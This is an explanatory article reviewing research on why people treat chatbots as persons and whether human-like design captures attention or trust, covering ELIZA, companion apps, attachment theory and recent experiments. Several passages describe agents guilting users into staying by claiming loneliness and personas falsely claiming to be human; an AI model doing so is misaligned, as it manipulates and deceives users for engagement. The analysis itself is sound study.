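# Human-like Conversational Agents and the Capture of User Attention

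## What are human-like conversational agents, and what does it mean for them to capture attention?

A conversational agent is software that holds a dialogue with a person by text or speech. Most current agents run on large language models, programs that write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* found that people often cannot tell such a program from a human being in a short typed chat. In the test, a judge chats with a person and a machine and has to pick out the person.

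People use these agents for help with code, homework and recipes. They also use them for companionship, and some firms sell agents for that purpose alone. Many sellers earn more when users stay longer or keep subscribing, so it matters whether the agents' human-like qualities benefit users, keep them using the product, or both.

### ELIZA

In the mid-1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, which most histories call the first chatbot. ELIZA searched the user's sentence for keywords, split the sentence around the highest-ranked one, swapped the pronouns and put the pieces into a template. It answered "You are very helpful" with "What makes you think I am very helpful". If no keyword matched, it printed a filler such as "Please go on" or returned to something the user had typed earlier.

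ELIZA kept the rules for each character in a separate file called a script. The famous script, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly repeats a patient's statements as questions. Weizenbaum chose the role because a therapist can ask about ordinary things without seeming ignorant. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024), Weizenbaum meant to build a platform for research on how people interpret and misinterpret a machine, and ELIZA became known as a chatbot by accident. Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025), working from source code found in the MIT archives in 2021, describe other scripts for mathematics tutoring and psychiatric research.

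A story about Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary made ELIZA famous. Weizenbaum wrote in 1967 that she had watched him build the program and knew it was a machine, but after typing a few sentences to it, she asked him to leave the room. By 1976 he was writing of "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Others later coined the term "ELIZA effect" for the tendency to read more understanding into a program's output than is there.

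The evidence for the story is thin. It is an anecdote, and its details vary between tellings. In the 1967 version, the secretary asked to try the program, but in a recording broadcast by the podcast 99% Invisible, Weizenbaum says he called her in and watched her type. An employee typing something personal while her boss reads it has reason to want him to leave, whatever she thinks of the machine. Berry and Ciston (2024) also compared versions of the sample dialogue Weizenbaum published and found signs of editing. In a printout from March 1965, the unhappy young woman hopes to get along with her father, but in the published text she hopes to get along with her mother. They suspect that he assembled the dialogue from several conversations, though they accept that a real secretary did use ELIZA.

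Natale argues in *If software is narrative* that the ELIZA anecdote reduced a complicated reception to a simple story of people being fooled. He also cites the sociologist Sherry Turkle's view that users kept the illusion going because they wanted to. Even on these readings, some people who knew they were typing to a program still told it personal things. The Turing test result therefore concerns people mistaking a machine for a person, while the ELIZA story concerns people responding socially to something they know is a machine. People who pay for a companion app are usually in the second situation.

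### How a language model becomes a character

ELIZA's split between a general program and a script has a loose modern counterpart. The general part comes from pretraining, in which a developer has a model predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of mostly human writing and adjusts its internal numbers after each error. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that predicting text about people accurately requires keeping track of what they know and want, as in a story where Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. A pretrained model can therefore continue a text in many voices, but it has no settled voice of its own. The developer can get a rough assistant out of it just by formatting the input as a dialogue and letting the model fill in the assistant's lines.

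Preference training narrows the range. Human raters compare pairs of replies, and the developer fits a second model that gives each reply a score *r*. In the standard version, the predicted chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. The developer then adjusts the language model towards high-scoring replies. The formula does not distinguish replies that raters liked for being correct from those they liked for being warm. Developers can also use the same methods to shape a model's traits and manner. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* describes this practice as largely unexplored in the public literature as of mid-2026. Outsiders don't know much about how the leading firms choose a personality.

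Marks and his co-authors describe the result as one character, the Assistant, selected from the many that the model can simulate. Their evidence includes some odd cases. One Claude model, when asked why humans crave sugar, wrote about "our ancestors", and another, running a vending business, told a customer it would deliver in person wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. It is hard to imagine anyone training a model to say these things. Marks and his co-authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and they are unsure how complete their account is. But if it is even roughly right, some human-likeness comes from the training text, and a developer who wants less of it has to remove it.

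The company running the service can then set a persona with a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the user's first message and usually hidden from the user. A few lines making the agent "Mia, a sarcastic night nurse who is always glad to hear from you" change its name, tone and claimed biography without retraining. The persona also shapes what the agent says about itself. In *The Ticker Tape*, Phillips asked an Oscar Wilde character on the companion service Character.AI in November 2026 whether it was human. It answered, as Wilde himself would have, that it was "quite human" and felt pain and joy.

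The last ingredient is memory. A language model ordinarily retains nothing from one chat to the next. The surrounding software stores old messages or a summary of them and inserts the relevant lines into the next prompt, so a question like "How did the interview go?" on Tuesday relies on a note saved on Monday.

None of this fixes the character firmly. Anthropic researchers simulated thousands of conversations with three open models and tracked how far each model's internal activity moved from its usual Assistant pattern. Conversations about coding kept the models close to that pattern, while therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about the model's own nature moved them steadily away. The users were simulated and the models (Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3) are well behind today's best, so the size of the effect in current products is unknown. The finding is still relevant to companion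 apps because they sell emotional conversation.

### The kinds of product

A companion app is a product built around a persistent character and a continuing relationship. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) contrasts this with a general-purpose assistant, where the user gets an answer and the session closes. The companion app Replika was on sale in early December 2026. *Replika AI Companion*, a product listing, describes text, voice and video chat, unprompted check-in messages, a free plan of around 100 messages, and a subscription from $79.99 a year that includes "full memory". Character.AI, long the best-known rival, filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026. *You can't rent continuity* (EshAlora, 2026) reports that it was still running a week later, that a court-supervised sale would decide its future, and that there was no word on who would get the users' chats.

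ChatGPT is the obvious example of a general-purpose assistant. *Tool or Companion?* notes that people seek companionship and emotional support from both types of agent, so the two types differ more in how they are marketed than in how people use them.

The other labels describe how an agent appears and can apply regardless of that division. A voice agent, such as ChatGPT's voice mode, listens and answers aloud. An embodied agent has a body or face, on a screen, in a headset or as a robot. EVE, a 3D companion released in China in April 2026, appears on a screen. Its operator suspended the service on the second day for lack of computing capacity. Augmented reality (AR) agents appear as characters placed in the user's view of the real surroundings. Replika's maker has offered an AR mode in its app that draws the avatar over the phone camera's picture.

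One product can be a companion, a voice agent and an embodied agent at once, and a finding about "chatbots" may hold for only some of these. For this reason, *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a 2026 review of 58 sources, sorted its evidence by type of system. It found that the studies of therapeutic chatbots were much stronger than those of open-ended companions.

### Human-like design and anthropomorphism

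Human-like design refers to properties of the agent: its name, tone, humour, voice, face and claimed feelings. Anthropomorphism occurs when users attribute human qualities to the agent. The two do not always occur together. ELIZA had next to no human-like design beyond its sentences, yet users confided in it, while many people give orders to a smart speaker with a warm voice and feel nothing towards it.

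The literature uses "anthropomorphism" for the human-like design of a system as well as for the user's tendency to see human qualities in it. *Humanizing Machines* (2025) treats it as a design property for developers to calibrate. In *All Too Human?*, Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues write of "anthropomorphic design features", which they consider often benign but which can lead users into emotional connections and over-reliance. The most influential example is Peter, Riemer and West's *The benefits and dangers of anthropomorphic conversational agents* (2025), which uses the term for systems based on language models that mimic human communication so well that people increasingly cannot tell them from human partners. They argue that advice not to anthropomorphise assumes the human qualities are only in the user's head, so it is of little use when the system itself displays fluent empathy and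 role-play. They call the resulting allure "anthropomorphic seduction" and ask whether designers should dehumanise the systems.

In an essay for general readers, *Evidence shows AI systems are already too much like humans*, Peter, West and Riemer (2025) call the work a comprehensive meta-analysis, which would normally mean a statistical pooling of many experiments. The work's own abstract more accurately calls it a perspective, since it argues from other people's studies of persuasion, empathy and role-play. The phrase is useful because of the systems it identifies, but it uses one word for both cause and response. An experimenter needs to separate the two in order to change the agent's tone and then measure whether the user's beliefs about the agent change.

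### Two senses of attention

In psychology, attention usually means where a person looks and what they notice from moment to moment. Researchers measure it in fractions of a second, with eye trackers or reaction times. In business, it means how much of a person's day a product takes up and how often they come back to it, measured with usage logs.

An agent can be good at catching people's attention but poor at holding it, or the reverse. A talking character in AR glasses might draw a pedestrian's eyes off the road for two seconds without adding to their weekly screen time. A text-only companion might occupy a user for two hours every evening.

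Attention capture, in either sense, is design that draws or holds a user's gaze or time beyond what the user set out to give. This is hard to detect from usage logs, because someone who planned a two-hour chat and had one has lost nothing, yet their log looks the same as that of someone who meant to stay ten minutes. To show capture, a study has to record what people intended, or assign them to different designs at random and ask afterwards whether they regret the time. The University of Sydney's *With AI, instead of super intelligence, we've created super communicators* (2025) predicts that engaging personalities could make chatbots "sticky", which is plausible, but a prediction alone does not show capture.

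Engagement means measured use. Suppose 1,000 people install a companion app on 1 March, and 200 of them open it on 31 March. Day-30 retention is 20%. If those 200 people hold 300 sessions that day, totaling 3,600 minutes and 9,000 messages sent by users, the average session lasts 12 minutes and includes 30 user messages, and the average user spends 18 minutes on the app. Individual use could vary widely around that average. If 20 of the 200 spend two hours each, the other 180 average under seven minutes.

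Churn is the share of users, usually paying ones, who stop in a given period. It compounds, so at 10% a month only 28 of every 100 subscribers remain after a year, compared with 54 at 5%. Halving churn in this case nearly doubles the number who remain, so firms have a strong interest in the moment when a user is about to leave.

None of these numbers measures satisfaction or benefit. A 12-minute session could be a pleasant conversation or an argument over a wrong answer. Satisfaction and benefit also need separate measures, because a person can enjoy every chat and still end up worse off months later. Measuring satisfaction requires asking users, while measuring benefit requires comparing their loneliness, sleep or grades with those of similar people who did not use the product.

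An agent can also engage users without making a profit. DoNews' *赛道顶流陨落，国内玩家“折戟”，AI陪伴何去何从？*, citing Reuters, reported that Character.AI had about 12 million users when it went bankrupt and was losing 8 to 9 million dollars a month. Every message uses computing power that the firm must pay for, so a firm funded by subscriptions gains more from renewals than from time spent chatting, while one funded by advertising gains from that time too.

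### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion here means changing a person's mind or behaviour by informing their reasoning with facts, arguments or honest appeals that they can inspect and reject. Manipulation influences a person by bypassing or exploiting that reasoning. When a user says goodnight, an agent that mentions their unfinished form due at nine is persuading them to stay by giving them a reason, while one that says it will be lonely all night is manipulating them by exploiting their guilt.

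A friend and a conversational agent can both appeal to emotion by saying they will be lonely when a conversation ends. The friend is stating a fact about herself, which may be a good reason to stay. On the usual view that language models have no such feelings, the agent's statement is just as persuasive even though it is false.

One practical test is whether the influence would persist once the user understood how it works. Peter and colleagues worry about a trusted companion that casually recommends a product. If a user discounts the recommendation after learning that the product's maker paid for it, they had been relying on a false belief about its source. The test is imperfect because some responses persist after full disclosure. Weizenbaum's secretary, for example, responded as she did even though she knew she was typing to a program.

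The definition does not require intent. If raters score clingy replies a little higher, preference training can produce a goodbye that makes users feel guilty, even though no employee wrote or asked for it. This goodbye still counts as manipulation if it keeps people talking by exploiting their guilt, though whether the company is to blame is a separate question.

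## Why do people treat a chatbot as a person?

In the early 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford University began laboratory tests of whether people respond socially to machines. Their theory, "computers are social actors", is that people automatically apply the social rules they use with other people to a computer, even when they know it has no feelings. Later explanations give more weight to what the user knows and needs, or to the bond that grows with repeated use. The theories differ on who will respond to a chatbot as a person, how long the response will last, and whether telling people they are talking to a machine helps.

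### Politeness to a computer

In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) describe taking established findings about how people treat each other, replacing one of the people with a computer and running the experiments again. One of these findings was about politeness. Most voters tell a mayor who asks how he is doing that he is doing well, but they give franker and more varied answers when a pollster asks about him.

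In the computer version, 22 people each used a computer that displayed only text and buttons. It presented 20 facts about Americans, such as how many teenagers kiss on a first date, then ran a test and displayed a message praising its own performance. Half of the participants rated the session on 22 adjectives using the same computer, and the other half did so on a different computer across the room. Those who used the same computer gave better ratings on 20 of the adjectives, and their answers varied less. Reeves and Nass found the same pattern when the comparison group used paper questionnaires, and again when the computers spoke, though adding a voice did not make people any more polite.

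Afterwards, all the participants denied that they would ever change an answer to be polite to a computer. They used computers daily, and many wrote programs themselves. Reeves and Nass considered whether participants were being polite to the programmer instead. But nobody reported thinking of the programmer, and the people who had used two computers assumed that one person had programmed both. If they were being polite to that person, switching computers should have made no difference. Reeves and Nass also rejected the idea that participants were playing make-believe, because nobody said they were. This argument is weaker, since they also argue that people cannot report accurately on these responses.

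Reeves and Nass argue that people evolved to treat anything that behaves socially as a person, without stopping to check, because for nearly all of human history it was one. They concluded that everyone responds this way, whatever their age or expertise, and that very weak cues are enough to trigger the response. They deny that this is anthropomorphism, but only because they use the word only for a sincere belief that an object is human.

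In *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, Fogg and Nass (1997) looked for changes in behaviour as well as in ratings. They had 76 people search for information on a computer, which they set up to give half the participants very useful results and the other half mediocre ones. Participants could then help a computer build a colour palette by comparing colours on the screen for as long as they liked. Some did this on the computer they had just used and others on an identical one.

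When a computer had given people useful results, they made an average of 11.0 comparisons for it and 5.9 for the other computer. They also worked longer for it, 104 seconds against 60, and made fewer mistakes. After mediocre results, people who stayed with the same computer made more mistakes than those who switched, which Fogg and Nass call retaliation. The experiment shows that people will give more time to a machine because it has been useful to them, but the favour was under two minutes of colour matching, so the result is weak evidence about larger commitments.

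### The failed replication

If the response comes from ancient habits of mind, thirty years of computer use should not have removed it. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) tested this by repeating the politeness experiment with the original scripts and 132 participants, mostly students in their early twenties at a Dutch university. In the original study, which had about ten people in each group, ratings averaged 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the different one. In the replication, both averages were 5.7, and the spread of answers no longer differed between the groups either.

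The original gap was about one and a half standard deviations (the usual measure of how much people differ), which is very large for a psychology experiment. The replication's margin of error was roughly a third of a standard deviation, so a slight politeness effect could still exist, but not one of the original size.

Heyselaar suggests that today's participants may assume all computers share data through the cloud, so moving to another computer no longer feels like talking to a third party. If so, people might have been polite on both computers. The averages fit this reading quite well, since both are close to the old "polite" score and well above the old "honest" one. But the comparison is loose, because Dutch students in 2022 may simply have liked the tutoring session more than Stanford students did.

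Her preferred explanation is novelty. In the early 1990s people used computers mainly for email and word processing, and a computer that commented on its own teaching was strange. She cites a study in which people chatted for three weeks with a chatbot meant to be a friend and rated it less intimate and less likeable each time. *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, a preprint, found the effect in adults aged 43 to 51 but not in those aged 18 to 29, and attributes the difference to familiarity.

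Novelty doesn't explain everything, though. People in their forties have used computers for decades, so familiarity would have to mean something like having grown up with them. Heyselaar also seems to sort earlier studies in a way that suits her argument, because she counts a voice navigation system from 2005 as novel and a text chatbot from 2003 as familiar.

The strength of the cues may matter as much. Nass and his colleagues deliberately gave their tutor no face or name, and it referred to itself as "this computer", never as "I". Such weak cues may have been enough to make a computer seem social in 1994, but not now. For similar reasons, Lombard and Xu argue that researchers should pay more attention to the quality of social cues. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* repeated a 2019 experiment on chatbots that write in a conversational, human tone. The tone still increased social presence,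 the user's sense of being with another social being, but the effects were generally smaller than before.

Human-like cues still prompt social responses, though people may be getting used to them. *Building a Stronger CASA* (Gambino, Fox and Ratan, 2020) suggests that people develop separate habits for dealing with machines as they gain experience. Heyselaar expects social responses to today's chatbots to fade within a generation. That seems too confident, because developers can keep adding new cues to chatbots, whereas the desktop computer in her experiment was as plain as the one used in 1994.

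### Who sees a person in the machine

The Stanford theory holds that everybody responds, but a theory proposed in 2007 by the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo predicts differences between people. They treat anthropomorphism as a kind of guesswork. *Anthropomorphizing Technology* explains that people cannot see into other minds, so they reason about both humans and non-human things from what they know about themselves and humans in general. In the 2007 theory, three factors determine how much people anthropomorphize.

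The first factor is how readily knowledge about humans comes to mind. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, a framework for research on robots, lists human shape, voice and gestures among the things that bring this knowledge to mind. People who have another way to understand the machine should rely less on what they know about humans. For example, a programmer can explain a chatbot's reply as predicted text, while a five-year-old has little to draw on except knowledge of people. The politeness of the programmers at Stanford is some evidence against a strong version of this prediction, though knowing how a machine works may help people correct a first impression even if it doesn't prevent one.

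Another factor is the need to predict and control what something will do. People who find uncertainty stressful should anthropomorphise more, as should people to whom the machine's behaviour matters a lot. An erratic machine should also invite more talk of what it "wants" than a reliable one. This offers a simpler account of Heyselaar's result than ancient instincts or novelty. By 2022, people didn't need a theory of mind to predict a desktop computer that showed facts in a fixed order. A language model that answers the same question differently from one day to the next is harder to predict.

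The last factor is the need for company. *Anthropomorphism of Robots* describes how people who need company look for sources of connection around them and invent them if necessary. Lonely people should therefore see a chatbot as more human. *Older adults' social responses to AI virtual humans in digital kinship contexts* applies this idea to animated characters that address older users as family.

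Interviews with Replika users fit this prediction. According to *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), Xie and Pentina found that people became attached when they were distressed, lacked human company and felt that the chatbot supported them. But they interviewed only 14 people, all of them users, so the study cannot show that lonely people are more likely to respond than others. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) also question the common view that lonely people deliberately seek comfort from companion chatbots. If people receive emotional support from a chatbot they opened for some other reason, loneliness is only one of the things that can lead to attachment.

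### One-sided bonds and attachment

People can become polite to a computer within minutes, while the bonds that Replika users describe take longer to form. Researchers have explained these bonds with two older theories, neither of them about software.

Donald Horton and Richard Wohl wrote in 1956 about parasocial relationships, the one-sided bonds that audiences form with media figures. A viewer may feel she knows a newsreader who has no idea that she exists. *INTIMA* (2025), a benchmark of companionship behaviour in language models, applies the idea to chatbots, where the conversation appears to go both ways but the relationship remains one-sided. The idea fits chatbots imperfectly because a chatbot, unlike a newsreader, answers the user and remembers her job interview. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) points out that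 the standard theory and questionnaires assume passive media and so do not match chatbots that converse.

Attachment theory began with infants and their carers, and psychologists later extended it to adults. It holds that distress drives people to seek out a figure who makes them feel safe. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that companion apps produce all four of the usual signs of attachment:

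- **Staying close.** Users keep the companion near. Some of Xie and Pentina's interviewees left the app open while they worked. In another study, Replika users rated their companion as closer to them than anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users rated ChatGPT below every human relationship.
- **Distress at separation.** Replika users expected to mourn the loss of their companion more than the loss of any other technology, and less only than the loss of a pet.
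- **A safe haven.** Users turn to the companion for comfort when they are upset.
- **A secure base.** Users feel safe enough to go out and do other things. De Freitas accepts that the evidence for this is the weakest of the four.

Some of this evidence would also fit a phone game, which people keep open at work and turn to when they are upset. The mourning result is harder to explain this way. Replika users expected to mourn the loss of their companion more than the loss of other things they liked, but they did not expect noticeably more disappointment, which is the normal response to losing a favourite product. However, these were active users imagining a loss, and De Freitas was one of the researchers who ran the study.

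He goes further and calls AI companions "hyper attachment" objects, meaning they provoke especially strong attachment. He compares objects, celebrities, pets, humans and AI companions on seven features, including empathy, availability and freedom from judgment, and credits only AI companions with all seven. He assigned these ratings himself rather than measuring the features. The availability rating is debatable. A companion answers at three in the morning, but *"Death" of a Chatbot* calls companions precarious attachment figures because an update can change their personality and a company can shut them down.

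De Freitas's more original idea concerns users' care for the chatbot. Psychologists distinguish the motive to seek comfort from the motive to give it to someone who seems distressed. Unlike a celebrity, who does not ask an individual fan for care, a chatbot can write that it is lonely or afraid. A user who then closes the app gives up a source of comfort and also feels that they are abandoning someone in need. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists a similar trait, a tendency to make users protective, among potential harms, and describes its causal account as speculative.

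The caregiving account makes two testable predictions. If experimenters strengthen a user's attachment, for example through personalisation or repeated chats, the chatbot's pleas should keep that user talking for longer. And if companions displace human company because users feel responsible for them, feelings of guilt and responsibility should predict the displacement even after researchers account for comfort-seeking. De Freitas presents both predictions but tests neither, so the account remains a plausible mechanism with little direct support.

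### Do users believe it is a person?

A notice that the user is talking to an AI corrects a false belief, so it should have little effect on someone who already knows. The politeness experiment doesn't show how much it matters whether users believe they are talking to a person, because it compared one computer with another and never with a human.

In *Media Inequality in Conversation* (2003), Shechtman and Horowitz made the missing comparison between how people talk to a program and how they talk to a person. They had 130 students discuss by text which items to save after a plane crash in the desert. They told some students that their partner was a computer program and others that it was a student in the next room, but all received replies from the same script. Students who believed their partner was human wrote 34.9 words per comment, compared with 27.9 for the others. They also made an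 average of 11.9 statements that were hostile or concerned the relationship, such as compliments, disclosures about themselves and attempts to take charge, compared with 2.8 for the others.

A few words of framing therefore cut this behaviour by about three quarters, which is a problem for the claim that people treat machines just as they treat people. Similarly, Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people made more effort to engage and appease an interviewer they took for a human than one they took for a computer. But in the experiment above, some social behaviour remained (2.8) when people knew they were talking to a machine, even though its replies came from a crude lookup table.

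Companion-app subscribers, like the students who knew their partner was a program, can know that an AI is engineered and still engage with it as a human-like companion. Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) call this "pragmatic anthropomorphism" in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* They built a chatbot called Day and had 22 adults talk to it for a month. One participant said it had "a mind of its own", though she knew she was using a chatbot.

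People who know that a chatbot is software can still hold other false beliefs about it. Yun and her co-authors cite a 2023 survey in which one in five US adults thought that some AI systems were already sentient. However, when users in a ten-country study were asked what made a chatbot seem human, they cited the flow of conversation more than sentience. *Chatbots as Social Companions* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2023) surveyed 82 Replika users and 135 people who did not use companion chatbots. In both groups, people who saw the chatbot as more conscious and human-like had more favourable opinions of it and saw more social benefit in it. The direction of causation is unclear, since someone who enjoys a companion chatbot may come to believe it has a mind.

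Users can also be wrong about what the agent's replies are for. Participants in the Day study did not know at first that the researchers had given the agent a strategy for each conversation, such as pressing for more detail about feelings or changing the subject. When the researchers revealed the strategies and the profiles the system had built of the participants, some felt more in control, while others stopped enjoying the chats.

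This suggests that disclosure works when people learn something new from it. An "AI" label matters a great deal to someone who thinks they are writing to a human, but probably much less to a regular Replika user, even if repeated. An explanation of why the agent keeps asking about their day could matter more to that user. But the Day study had only 22 participants, and their reactions were mixed, so it can't show how large the effect would be or whether it would last.

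### The cues that current models give

Whichever theory is right, the cues come from the agent's output, and language models produce many more of them than the Stanford tutor did. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) introduces AnthroBench, a test that counts these cues and covers 14 behaviours in four categories.

| Category | Behaviours counted |
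|---|---|
| Claims to be a person | Sentience, personal history, personal relationships, use of words such as "I" and "we" |
| Claims to have inner states | Desires, emotions, agency |
| Claims to have a body | Physical form, movement, sensory experience |
| Building a relationship with the user | Empathy, validation, relatability, explicit mention of friendship or romance |

The researchers wrote 120 opening questions that invite human-like answers, such as one about the chatbot's favourite childhood activity. They had a language model adapt each question to eight everyday scenarios, including planning a trip and recovering from burnout, making 960 openings. The same model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, then played the user in a five-turn conversation for each opening. Three judge models checked every reply for 13 of the behaviours, and a behaviour counted if at least two judges found it. The researchers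 measured pronoun use with a simple word count.

Simulated users make the test easy to repeat, but they are useful only if they write roughly as people do. Crowdworkers who read 290 of the dialogues rated the simulated users as more human-like than the chatbots (4.46 versus 3.47 on a five-point scale). Using other models to simulate the users changed the counts but not the ranking of the four categories.

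Researchers tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, and found similar patterns of human-like behaviour in all four. Relationship-building was the most common category, followed by first-person pronouns. Only first-person pronouns and validation (affirming the user's feelings or opinions) appeared in more than half of every model's messages. Human-like behaviour was most frequent in conversations about friendship and life coaching. In one sample reply, a model advised a user who got anxious at parties by describing what it said had worked for itself, including deep breaths and stepping outside for a few minutes.

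Ibrahim and her co-authors suspect that developers train models to be friendly but to avoid mentioning a family or a childhood. A notice that the user is talking to an AI conflicts with a false claim about a childhood but not with a sympathetic reply, so the most common cues would remain even with an honest label.

For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came in the second to fifth turns. A test of only the model's opening reply would miss them. This pattern could arise even if models don't become more human-like as a conversation goes on. If a behaviour had a steady 10% chance of appearing in any reply, it would first appear after the opening reply in about 76% of the five-turn conversations containing it.

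Pairs of neighbouring replies give better evidence of a build-up. A reply was more likely to show human-like behaviour if the one before it had done so, especially for the rarer claims about bodies and inner states. One claim may prompt the next, since a model continues the text it has already written. But some topics also lead to these claims throughout a conversation, which would produce the same clustering.

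To check that the behaviour counts reflect how real users see a chatbot, the researchers had 1,101 adults chat for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, one instructed to show many of the behaviours and the other to show few. On average, people rated the first version's human-likeness at 4 out of 5 and the second's at 3.25. A random person from the first group gave a higher rating than a random person from the second about 70% of the time, counting ties as half. People in the first group were also somewhat more likely to describe the chatbot in words that suit a human.

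This is good evidence that a model's behaviour changes how human it seems, at least within a single chat. However, the two versions differed in every category, so the experiment doesn't show which behaviours caused the effect. The four models tested also date from 2024, and today's models may have different profiles. The researchers released the code, so developers can run the test on newer models and with longer conversations.

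## Does human-like design make people engage more and trust more?

Warnings about human-like chatbots usually assume that human-like design leads users to see the agent as a person, that this makes them use and trust it more, and that misplaced trust leads to harm. The AnthroBench experiment with two versions of Gemini supports the first claim, since people found the version with more human-like behaviour more human. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) tested the second with 3,500 people in ten countries, who chatted live with OpenAI's GPT-4o in their own languages. Three of the four authors work at Google, which makes chatbots, and the lead author did the research while there.

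### What people notice

In the first of two experiments, 1,100 people talked with the chatbot about food and cooking for four to five minutes. The researchers instructed it to be friendly but not to claim to be human or to have a body or emotions. Afterwards, about 68% of people rated it somewhat or completely human-like, and 25% rated it machine-like. Most also rated it intelligent (90%), empathetic (78%) and conscious (75%).

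The figure for consciousness probably overstates what people believe. When the researchers asked what had made the chatbot feel human or not, fewer than 0.5% of people mentioned consciousness. More common answers were the flow of the conversation (32.1%), whether the chatbot understood their perspective (24.4%) and how fast it replied (22.5%). These figures include complaints, so the 22.5% includes anyone who thought it typed too fast to be human. The wording of the scale also matters. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 US adults to rate ChatGPT from 1 to 100, where 1 meant that it clearly has no conscious experiences. About 43% chose 1, and half of the ratings were 6 or lower.

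The percentages for what people mentioned are rough. A Gemini model sorted the answers into 38 categories, and when two of the researchers sorted 100 people's answers by hand, they agreed only weakly (an average kappa of 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The percentages are therefore too noisy to rank perspective-taking above response speed, but the noise can't explain a gap between 32% and almost nothing.

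People in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil rated the chatbot's human-likeness 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The researchers grouped the countries after seeing the scores, which may make the divide look cleaner than it is. Across all ten countries, 80% of people said they would prefer a chatbot even more human-like than the one they had just used. This preference gives companies a reason to make chatbots more human-like, regardless of the effect on trust.

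### Changing the design

The second experiment, with 2,400 people in six of the countries, varied the chatbot's appearance and delivery separately from its sociability. The human-like version had a name, such as Alex, and a human emoji as its picture. It wrote informally and varied the length of its messages and the speed of its replies. The machine-like version had a robot emoji and answered quickly in a neutral, uniform style. A sociable chatbot showed warmth, asked friendly follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style, while a less sociable one kept to facts and the task.

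Combining the two aspects gives four chatbots, and each participant talked to one of them. This 2 x 2 design shows the effect of each change alone and whether their combined effect is greater than the sum of the two.

Human-like appearance and delivery raised the chatbot's human-likeness rating by 0.21 points on a five-point scale, and sociability raised it by 0.18. Together they raised it by 0.386, almost exactly the sum. This shift is modest, about half the gap between the two versions of Gemini in AnthroBench. Ratings of intelligence, competence and consciousness did not clearly change. The experiment compares a fairly human-like chatbot with a more human-like one, because even the least human-like version was GPT-4o, which most people in the first experiment had found human-like with only a friendly prompt.

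People who talked to the most human-like version also engaged more than those who talked to the least human-like one, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. This means a random user of the most human-like version would score higher on engagement than a random user of the least human-like one about 57% of the time.

It is unclear whether people sent more messages or longer ones. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues report a difference in the number of messages, but their figure plots average message length. Their explanation, that people write more in reply to a wordier chatbot, fits length much better. The most human-like version also paused as a person might, which would normally leave time for fewer messages in a short chat.

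If the measure is length, people were matching the chatbot's wordiness, which is weak evidence that it held their attention. The chat ended after five minutes at most, so the experiment could not show whether people would have stayed for an hour or come back the next day, the kinds of engagement companies earn money from. The analysis was also exploratory, so it needs repeating with the measure fixed in advance.

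### The trust game

To measure trust, the researchers used a game that economists introduced in 1995. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) argues that it suits relations between people and AI because a player has to take a voluntary risk on what the other player will do. Each participant received 100 points, worth real money, and chose how many (*x*) to send to the chatbot. The researchers tripled that amount, and the chatbot decided how many points (*y*) to send back. The participant ended with

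$$(100 - x) + y$$

If a person sends 60 points, the chatbot receives 180. The person finishes with 130 points if the chatbot returns half and 40 if it returns nothing. The amount sent measures the person's trust.

People sent almost exactly the same amount to the most human-like chatbot as to the least human-like one (*p* = 0.97). Their answers to direct questions about trust did not differ overall either.

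A high *p*-value alone is poor evidence that two groups are the same, because a tiny experiment can easily produce one even when the groups differ. An equivalence test is designed for this question: the researcher names the smallest difference that would matter and checks whether the data rule out differences at least that large in either direction. With about 600 people per group, the margin of error here is roughly 0.11 standard deviations each way. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 a small effect, so the experiment rules out even a small effect of the redesign on the amount sent.

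That limit applies only to this redesign. Seeing a chatbot as human could have a larger effect on trust, because the redesign raised perceived human-likeness by only about a third of a standard deviation. If each standard deviation of human-likeness added 0.3 standard deviations of trust, a respectable effect, the redesign would have raised trust by about 0.1 standard deviations, which is within the margin of error. The experiment is good evidence against a strong effect of human-likeness on trust, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one.

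The instructions may also have hidden an effect. The researchers told participants that the chatbot was motivated to maximise its own points, and in a single-round game, a player with only that goal sends nothing back. This gave every participant the same reason for caution, whatever the chatbot's manner. The game also measures whether people expect a chatbot to be generous with money, while most worries about chatbots are about whether people believe what chatbots tell them.

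### Brazil and Japan

The overall averages could hide differences between countries. In Brazil, people who talked to a more human-like chatbot were more eager to use it again and more inclined to see it as a good friend and to say they trusted it. In Japan, people whose chatbot had the human-like appearance and delivery without the sociability scored lower on all three measures than people who used the least human-like version.

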